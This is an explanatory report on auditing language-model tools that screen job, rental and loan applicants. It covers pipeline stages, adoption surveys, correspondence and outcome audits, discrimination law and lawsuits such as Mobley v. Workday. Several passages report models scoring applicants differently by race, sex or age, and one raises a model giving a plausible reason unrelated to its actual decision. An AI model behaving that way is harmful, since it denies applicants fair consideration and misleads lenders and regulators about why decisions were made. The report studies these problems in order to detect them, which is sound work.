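# Auditing language models used to screen job applicants and tenants

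## How language models are used to screen applicants

In applicant screening, an employer, landlord or lender decides which applications to consider further. Software has helped with this for decades, and in the last few years some of it has come to rely on large language models. These models, which are used in products such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. An employer can give such a model a job description and a résumé and get an assessment of the candidate within seconds.

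An audit of a screening model tests whether its assessments of applicants differ by race, sex or another trait that discrimination law protects. A model can do several different tasks in the screening process, sometimes within one company, and the auditor should choose tests that fit the task.

### One application, from upload to shortlist

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide screening into parsing, encoding, scoring, shortlisting and a final human decision. When a bookkeeper uploads her résumé as a PDF, for example, software first extracts her employers, dates, degrees and skills from a document that may have two columns and headings she made up. A language model can do this parsing. If the parser drops her accounting certificate, no later step will restore it, even though parsing hardly looks like a decision.

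Next the system compares her résumé with the job description. Early applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers keep applications, did this with keyword filters. As *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) recounts, they searched for exact matches and scored a résumé by how often the required terms turned up, so "accounts payable" earned nothing against an advertisement for "bookkeeping". Newer systems use an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The software turns the résumé into one such list, $a$, and the job description into another, $b$, and computes their cosine similarity:

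$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and typically drops as the texts have less in common. The model writes nothing at this step, and usually nobody gives it instructions, so there is no obvious place to tell it to ignore her name. If the name is still in the text, it can affect the numbers just as any other word can.

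Fully evaluating every applicant with a large model often takes too much computation, but computing embeddings for all of them is feasible. *Synapse* (2026) therefore proposes a résumé-matching system that uses embeddings to retrieve a broad set of candidates and a language model to rerank them. An auditor who tests only the reranking model will miss what happened to applicants dropped in the retrieval step.

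If the bookkeeper gets through, the language model receives a prompt, which is input text containing the recruiter's or vendor's instructions, the job description and her résumé. The model can act on a request like "rate this candidate" because of instruction tuning, which is further training on sample requests and suitable answers. Its answer may vary between runs, depending partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. At a high temperature, the same résumé might score 82 on one run and 74 on the next.

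Prompts also differ in the response format they specify. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025. One of them has ChatGPT calculate a percentage match between résumé and job description, which she called "a helpful tip". In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models to act as a candidate screening agent and answer yes or no. A recruiter can also paste in a batch of résumés and ask for a ranking, in which the bookkeeper's place depends on who else is in the batch. The format matters to an auditor because the same tendency can look large in one format and disappear in another. If a model gives women 80 where it gives men 82, the difference changes no decisions with a cut-off of 60 but quite a few with a cut-off of 81.

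Summaries are harder to audit because they don't have to include a verdict. Another recruiter uses a note-taking program to summarize each interview and puts the summary in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. People rarely open the full transcript. If the summary leaves out the bookkeeper's strongest answer, the omission won't show up in any score.

Punzi and colleagues leave the final decision to human staff, and most of the recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study felt that they made it, though their accounts of their work give some reason for doubt. One used an internal AI tool to filter candidates and saw no need to check the ones it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% of candidates approved by an AI agent on to interviews, but still felt in control because the agent did only what she told it to. Some recruiters also used models to draft job descriptions,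 interview questions and scoring rubrics, so a model may have shaped the criteria before the bookkeeper applied. Surati and colleagues sought out people who already used generative AI, so their 22 interviews can't show how common these practices are among recruiters generally.

The employer often knows little about the model. A vendor may build its product on another company's closed model, and Punzi and colleagues trace what each party learns in that case under the European Union's AI Act. The model's developer must give the vendor fairly high-level documentation, though less than it must give regulators. The vendor gives the employer instructions for use, and the employer sees the outputs. An update to the underlying model can shift scores even if the employer changes no settings, which limits how long an audit result stays valid. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) proposes that companies instead run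 an open model on their own machines, which lets them inspect more and control when the model changes.

### Rental applications and loan files

Job applicants write their own résumés, but much of a rental applicant's file comes from other people. According to TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), the applicant supplies personal details, proof of income and references, and consents to a search of credit, criminal and eviction records. Landlords used to receive only the raw reports from these searches. Screening companies now also sell a risk score, a recommendation to accept or decline, or a prediction of whether the tenant will pay late, leave early or damage the property.

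The name on a rental application may suggest the applicant's race or sex to whoever reads the file, and it also determines which records the screening company finds. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* points to hundreds of federal lawsuits over systems that matched an applicant to the records of somebody with a similar name. An auditor who changes only the name on a finished file will not detect these errors.

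A loan file is mostly numbers: the amount requested, income, existing debts, credit history and, for a mortgage, the value of the property. It contains little free text, perhaps a letter explaining a missed payment or a loan officer's notes. Lenders have long used statistical credit scores to assess the numbers, so they may use a language model to read documents or write up the file even where an older formula still makes the recommendation.

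### How many organizations use such tools

Published figures for employers run from under a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, largely because the surveys ask different people about different things.

SHRM, the US association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. SHRM reports that the most common recruiting uses include screening and matching résumés, writing job postings and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens with AI is probably below 27%. The survey is flawed because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. It also covers only organizations that employ an HR professional. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyzes a nationally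 representative US Census Bureau survey, which found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Since only 18% of firms used AI for any purpose, SHRM's 27% for recruiting is very unlikely to hold for American firms in general.

Commercial surveys of hiring managers report much higher figures. Resume Genius, a résumé-writing company, found that nearly 80% used AI during recruitment, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, and another Resume Genius survey found 87%. The *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) from Hirevue, which sells hiring software, gives 43% for résumé screening specifically, from over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide. The surveys differ widely on whether a person still looks at the application. In the first Resume Genius survey, 6% of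 managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In the survey behind WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% said AI automatically rejected applicants before a human saw them. Wording may explain part of the difference, since a fixed rule that removes everyone without a required license could count as automatic rejection.

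The larger problem is that most of these figures mix language models with older software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common claim that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm, but that figure covers hiring algorithms of every kind. Where surveys separate the two, the language-model share is smaller. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a November 2025 business survey in which firms employing 78% of workers used some form of AI, compared with 54% for generative AI and language models. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, in The Brussels Times, reports that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025 and 11.8% used it to analyze written language. Both comparisons cover all business purposes, not just hiring. A fair guess is that a minority of US employers screen applicants with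 a language model, and that large employers do so more often because they have the most applications to review.

TechEquity surveyed about 400 landlords in California. Almost two-thirds received a score or recommendation that TechEquity classes as AI-generated, and 37% said they followed the screening company's advice without further review. TechEquity did not separate language models from other scoring methods. Another figure in circulation, that more than 90% of landlords require tenant screening, comes from a 2017 survey and does not measure AI use.

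The closest figure for lenders comes from the US Census Bureau, which found that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI for some purpose in May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms (Digital Watch, *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*). That figure includes uses unrelated to lending, such as an insurer drafting advertisements with a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how many lenders use models in loan decisions.

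### Two meanings of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. A model does this if it rates the bookkeeper lower than it would rate a man with the same résumé. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. For example, a landlord could cause disparate impact by rejecting everyone with an eviction filing. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights notes that landlords can file for any reason, and that a filing can stay in background checks for years after a court dismisses it.

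The basic measurement for disparate impact is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the employer, landlord or lender advances or approves. If 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men get an interview, the selection rates are 30% and 40%.

A proxy is a detail that correlates with a protected trait but isn't one itself. Karvonen and Marks added a line about membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory), and the models' decisions still showed racial bias. Deleting names is therefore not enough to remove the signal of race from a résumé. As Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college can also suggest prestige or region, so a gap between colleges is harder to interpret than a gap between names. Writing about housing in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*,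 Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) classify the direct use of a proxy as disparate treatment and the wider effects of a system that uses no proxy as disparate impact, though one system can produce both.

### Correspondence tests and outcome audits

In a correspondence test, an auditor sends a decision-maker fictitious written applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the responses. Researchers tested human employers this way long before language models existed. Two such applications form a matched pair. Because nothing else differs, a gap that persists over many pairs must come from the signal, so the method is well suited to finding disparate treatment, and it is also inexpensive. Karvonen and Marks ran their test from outside any employer, using their own prompts and real résumés on which they varied the names. Outsiders usually lack the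 vendor's prompt, parser and cut-off, so their results describe a model under their own instructions, and a product that uses the same model may behave differently.

An outcome audit compares real applicants' results by group, without altering their applications. Bommasani and colleagues audited pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The software is not a language model, but the same method can be used to audit one. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a gap too small to raise concern under the usual US rule of thumb. But of the 772 individual positions that they could test for Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact, the measured shortfall that can support a claim of disparate impact.

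Outcome audits have weaknesses too. Only 40% of the pymetrics applicants had reported their race. And auditors cannot tell from selection rates alone why the rates differ between groups, since the groups may also differ in experience or in how well they fit the job.

The two methods need different access, and few parties are well placed for both:

| Who runs it | Correspondence test | Outcome audit |
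|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Easy on a publicly available model; testing a vendor's product takes an account or the vendor's cooperation | Needs a data agreement with whoever holds the records |
| Vendor | Can test the whole system with its real prompt and cut-off | Holds scores across many clients, but may lack applicants' race and the final decisions |
| Employer or lender | Can submit test applications through its own system, if the contract allows | Holds the decisions, and sometimes applicants' race and sex |
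| Landlord | Awkward, because an invented tenant has no credit or court records to find | A landlord with a few units has too few applicants; the screening company has more |

Outside researchers who use a company's data need a carefully written agreement. Bommasani and colleagues signed one that barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing their research. It also required them to keep company information confidential, and their access to the data lasted only until the end of 2025.

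## What discrimination law asks an audit to show

An audit result is useful in court only if it bears on something one side has to prove. Most of the relevant US law is older than language models, and Congress wrote separate laws for each kind of application. For jobs, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. The Fair Housing Act governs rentals and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act governs all lending.

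### Proving disparate treatment

Employers seldom admit that they rejected someone because of her sex, so courts let claimants prove intent indirectly, using steps the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The claimant starts with a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California discussed below, gives the usual elements. The claimant must belong to a protected group, be qualified for the job and have suffered a rejection or similar harm. She must also show that similar people outside the group were treated better, or that something else about the rejection suggests discrimination. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, but it does not have to prove that the reason was the real one. Finally, the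 claimant must persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext.

Suppose a model scores the bookkeeper at 74 and the employer explains that it interviewed only people who scored 80 or more. Normally she could not find a man with the same career to compare herself with, but a correspondence test creates one. The auditor submits her résumé under a man's name, enough times to average out the variation between runs, and checks whether the average score reaches 80. If it does, the low score is no longer an independent reason for rejecting her, because her sex helped to produce it.

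How much the trait must matter depends on the statute. Under Title VII, a claimant can win by showing that sex was a motivating factor among others, although the employer avoids damages if it proves it would have rejected her anyway. An age claimant must show that the employer would not have rejected him but for his age. For an age claim, the auditor should therefore report how many decisions change, as well as the average difference in scores.

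The law treats a gap the same way whichever group it favors. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that claimants from majority groups face the same standard as everyone else, so an employer can't treat a gap as harmless because its model favors women.

### Proving disparate impact

JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against job requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers, regardless of the employer's intent. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

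A claimant has to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and show that the practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This burden is heavier than in a disparate-treatment case, where the employer only has to offer a reason. Even if the employer proves its defense, the claimant can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that serves the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

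An outcome audit shows the disparity. In the earlier example, the employer interviewed 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, is 0.75 for women. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, but with so few applicants, chance alone could easily produce this difference.

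Identifying the practice responsible requires records from inside the system. If the parser loses the bookkeeper's certificate and the scoring model then marks her down for lacking it, an audit of final decisions cannot show which component caused the harm. Title VII lets a claimant treat the whole process as one practice, but only if she can prove that its elements are inseparable. An employer also cannot excuse a discriminatory step by balancing the numbers later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected that defense from a state agency that had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white candidates after a written test had screened many Black candidates out. Counts are therefore worth keeping for every stage, not just for hires.

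Neither kind of bias audit shows that a score is job-related. The employer needs a validation study to show that people with high scores do the job better. A second audit can help a claimant with the last step, which is to offer an alternative. If the same applicants go through a different model or prompt and the disparity shrinks while the shortlist is just as good, she can propose that model or prompt. The alternative has to apply the same rule to everyone, because Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex.

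### Age, rentals and loans

An employer can defend a practice that causes an age disparity by proving that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. Whether job applicants can bring claims over such a disparity depends on where they sue. HR Dive (2026) reports that the federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits limit these claims to existing employees, while the federal trial court in San Francisco allows them for applicants. An outcome audit showing that a model passes over older applicants could therefore support a federal claim in California but be useless for one in Illinois or Florida.

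In housing, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), but warned that a statistical disparity is not enough unless a policy caused it. Tenants relied on the doctrine to sue SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening scores. A landlord can respond that the policy serves a valid interest, such as collecting rent, but may still lose if a less harmful policy would also serve that interest.

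The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. Regulators long held that it does, and mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act. Lending law also affects what an auditor can measure. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex, but federal rules generally bar other consumer lenders from asking. An auditor of car loans may therefore have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates carry over into the selection rates. The act separately requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. If a language model gives a plausible reason unrelated to the decision, the lender can violate this requirement even if it treats all groups alike.

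### Whether a name-based gap is treatment or impact

Suppose a model advances 40% of résumés with typically White names and 30% of the same résumés with distinctively Black names. The callback gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions, is 10 percentage points. Lawyers can interpret this result in at least two ways.

If changing only the name on an application changes a model's output, that is, on one reading, disparate treatment, and unusually clear evidence of it. The Supreme Court explained in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that to test whether a trait caused a decision, one changes only that trait and sees whether the decision changes. A correspondence test does almost exactly this, using a name as a proxy for the trait. No bad motive is needed if the rule itself depends on the trait. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Court found that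 a battery maker had discriminated by barring fertile women from jobs with lead exposure, even though the company said it wanted to protect their future children.

The objection is that managers at Johnson Controls wrote an explicit rule, while an employer that buys a screening model has typically decided only to score every résumé with the same software. The employer's intentions are neutral, the vendor's may be too, and courts have no settled way of attributing intent to a model. On this view, the gap is harm caused by a neutral practice, so a claimant should plead disparate impact.

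She would then need more than the gap. Suppose one in five of the employer's Black applicants has a distinctive name that lowers their selection rate from 40% to 30%, and the rest are selected at the same 40% rate as White applicants. The selection rate for Black applicants is $0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 38\%$, and the impact ratio is $38/40 = 0.95$, well above the four-fifths threshold. An outcome audit would not flag the model, even though applicants with distinctive names have lost a quarter of their chances. In the earlier example, the landlord who rejects everyone with an eviction filing has a callback gap of zero, but the policy may have a large disparate impact.

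The treatment theory fits the measurement better, since the model responds only to a signal of race. Its weak point is intent, which probably depends on what the company knew. A vendor that has never tested its model can say it didn't know about the gap. The practice is much harder to describe as neutral if an audit has found a persistent gap and the vendor keeps selling the product unchanged. Courts in the western United States hold that awareness of a policy's unequal effects is not enough to show intent, but those rulings concern policies that ignore the protected trait. A claimant would argue that a model that reacts to race is different. Her safest option is to plead both theories where the facts allow.

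A plaintiff also has to show that the model harmed a real person. A fictitious applicant cannot sue, and an average gap across thousands of invented résumés does not establish that the system ever scored the plaintiff's own. To establish that, she needs the employer's or vendor's logs, and ideally a rerun of her application on the model version that processed it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells human-resources software, including a platform that many large companies use to take job applications. Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him, in one case at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI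 Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then supported him, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted.

Workday argued that the statutes apply to employers and employment agencies and that it was neither. In the district court's July 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if its customers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Under this theory, a spreadsheet maker is not an agent when an employer uses its software to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the employer decides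 whom to reject.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer agreed that the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that, without vendor liability, apparently no one would be liable for that discrimination. Her reasoning depends on the function the customer delegated to the vendor, so it should apply equally to a vendor that uses a language model.

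The judge allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. He may ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence. She accepted that the software could have detected his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation in 1995. A test that swaps names but leaves dates such as the graduation year unchanged will miss much of what a model can infer about age.

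At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, and Lin thought that 100 rejections across many industries made discrimination plausible. The rejections alone would be weak proof of it. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that Workday's platform received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers. That is about 13 applications for each offer, so people of every age and race get long runs of rejections. Only a comparison with similar applicants could show whether age or race made the runs longer.

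In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the Northern District of California, applied a lenient standard, and its only immediate effect was to have other applicants over 40 notified of the case. She found that these applicants shared a central question, whether Workday's AI recommendation system had a disparate impact on people of their age. Workday denied that it recommended anyone, but Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." When Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

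Workday next challenged the legal basis of the age claim. Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants could bring disparate impact claims, and she later refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

By then, three more named plaintiffs had joined the case, and the plaintiffs had added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed most of the new claims to proceed. She applied California's employment discrimination law even where the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also kept a claim that the software picks up proxies for illness, including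 medical leave. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as another example. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so its merits remain undecided.

On September 14 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10 Workday opposed this and moved to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If Workday wins, those people would have to sue individually. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of both filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Customers can switch the three features at issue on or off, and Workday says two different companies built them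 and trained them on different data. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

The missing ages are a real difficulty for the plaintiffs, although an auditor could estimate many of them from graduation dates. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most applications fail at both sets of employers whether or not the features discriminate. A proper test would compare how much less often older applicants succeed than younger ones at each set of employers. Workday denies the allegations and said in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).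 Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik made a different kind of legal claim when they sued Eightfold AI on January 20, 2026. Eightfold sells software that ranks job candidates, and its customers include Microsoft and Chevron. The plaintiffs allege that the company compiles data from social media and other online sources into reports that applicants never see (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Some reports allegedly label an applicant a "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer has read the application (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

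The plaintiffs suing Eightfold rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law governing companies that compile reports about people for decisions on credit, jobs and housing. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, an employer must get an applicant's permission before ordering one and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to keep the reports accurate, and would have to investigate any entry she disputes. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed in a California state court, also makes claims under state law. The case has since moved to federal court.

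Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it only makes software that employers use to analyze, for their own use, information that applicants provide. The dispute may therefore depend on where the data came from. A model that reads only the résumé the bookkeeper uploaded looks like an internal tool, but adding a profile assembled from other websites makes it look much more like a background check. The National Law Review raises a possible exemption for information about a person's own dealings with whoever writes the report, but this seems a poor fit for scraped data.

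None of these claims requires proof that the scores differ by race or sex, so a correspondence test would not help. An auditor would instead trace each statement in a sample of reports back to its source and count the errors. The act already covers ordinary tenant-screening reports, so the same check is useful for landlords, especially because a tenant may be matched to someone else's court record.

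### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While *Mobley* proceeded on a disparate impact theory, the federal government was abandoning the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to end its use "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible," as quoted in Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC planned to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025.

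The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted and applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, answered on June 9, 2026 that they were not. The opinion's targets included the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that three weeks later the EEOC also rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old.

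In its press release, the Justice Department argues that the guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination. An employer that is liable for unequal numbers, regardless of intent, has a reason to choose people by race to even them out. The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of exposing hidden intent. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an employer would then need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

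The worry about pressure is partly justified for screening software, because a vendor could quickly raise its impact ratio by giving each group its own cut-off. But Title VII already forbids that, and disparate-impact doctrine lets an employer keep a disparity it can justify. The proposed standard is also hard to reconcile with the text Congress enacted in 1991, which requires an employer to demonstrate business necessity. The National Women's Law Center (2026) accuses the Office of Legal Counsel of confusing disparate impact with affirmative action, which falls under different legal rules.

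The opinion changes less than its language suggests. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that it binds only the EEOC, and applicants can still sue under the statute. But they have lost an agency that could investigate at public expense, and employers will probably repeat the constitutional argument in court until a higher court rules on it. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general responded on September 17, 2026 with joint guidance that disparate impact remains enforceable under state and federal law. If judges accepted the Justice Department's view, impact ratios would be weaker evidence, and name-based tests, which bear directly on disparate treatment, would become more valuable.

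Housing and lending regulators moved in the same direction. Early in 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to rescind its rule on discriminatory effects. State attorneys general objected that the department had misread the case law, given no reasoned explanation and cut the comment period from the usual 60 days to 30 (Orrick, 2026). Without the rule, tenants could still rely on the *Inclusive Communities* decision, but they would lose the rule's detailed instructions on who must prove what.

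For loans, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to state in its regulation that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. It argued that the act lacks the wording about effects found in Title VII. This argument is stronger than the one about Title VII, because Congress wrote the doctrine into that statute. Since no Supreme Court decision establishes that the credit act allows these claims, a borrower outside the mortgage market stands to lose more from the change than a tenant or job applicant does.

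### Duties in the states and the European Union

Several states have passed their own laws or rules. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) covers Illinois and Connecticut. Mills (2026) adds in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that part of the Connecticut act took effect a year before its notice requirements. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on both the companies that develop hiring and credit-scoring systems and those that use them.

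| Place | Who must comply | Testing and disclosure | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Employers with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year | No required test; a ban on AI with a discriminatory effect and on zip codes as a proxy; notice that the employer uses AI | January 1, 2026; detailed notice rules on hold as of June 2026 |
| California, civil rights rules | Employers with five or more employees, and their agents | No required test, but testing or its absence can count as evidence; records kept for four years | October 1, 2025 |
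| California, privacy rules | Larger businesses that let automated tools largely replace human judgment on jobs, housing or credit | Notice before use, an explanation on request and usually a way to opt out or appeal | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Developers and users of high-risk systems, under the 2024 act | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, under the 2024 act | The 2024 act never took effect; the governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026 |
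| Connecticut | Employers whose tool is a substantial factor in a decision | No required test, but testing can count as evidence; notice of the tool's name and purpose and of the data it analyzes | October 1, 2026 for the rule that using AI is no defense; October 1, 2027 for notices |
| European Union | Developers and users of high-risk hiring and credit-scoring systems | Developers: checks of data for bias, and technical documentation; users: human oversight and notice to applicants | August 2, 2026 in the act as passed; December 2, 2027 under the delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 |

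Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, the laws in Illinois, California and Connecticut do not require a published bias audit, but employers there still have a reason to test. In Illinois, they are liable for discriminatory effects whether or not they looked for them. In California and Connecticut, a record of careful testing may help their defense. The same record could hurt an employer that found a disparity and did nothing about it.

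Older guides to these laws can be misleading, especially on Colorado. In March 2026, HR Dive was still reporting that the state's 2024 act would take effect at the end of June, after an earlier postponement from February. By mid-May, Colorado had replaced the act with SB 26-189, so employers there are better off working from the text of the new law.

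## Building matched applications: the correspondence test

Researchers in Britain were running correspondence tests on employers by 1970. People who audit models today still borrow the designs, and often the applicant names, from two later American experiments.

### The experiments of 2004 and 2022

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Then they counted the employers who phoned or emailed to arrange an interview.

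Of the 2,435 résumés with White names, 9.65% got a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. This gap of 3.20 percentage points is about as large as the increase from eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points on average. This effect varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. In a 2021 working paper on the same experiment, Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should keep false accusations to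 about 5% of those identified. Men and women heard back at about the same rate overall, but some companies favored women and others favored men, according to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by the research center J-PAL. An average near zero can therefore result from discrimination in both directions, which is a good reason to test each screening product separately.

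Later papers don't always quote these gaps the same way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the 2022 gap as 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. Gao, Jiang and Yan conclude that the 2.12-point gap they measured in GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, is larger than the human one. The GPT-3.5 gap is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report in their abstract.

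### Paired testers in housing

Renting usually involves a conversation, so housing researchers sent people instead of written applications. In a paired test, two testers, one Black and one White but otherwise alike in appearance and behavior, ask about the same apartment. The researcher compares what the agent tells and shows them. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) traces such audits back to the civil rights movement, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development published a national study in 1979. Testers, unlike fictitious applicants, can also sue. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue over a false statement that no apartments were available.

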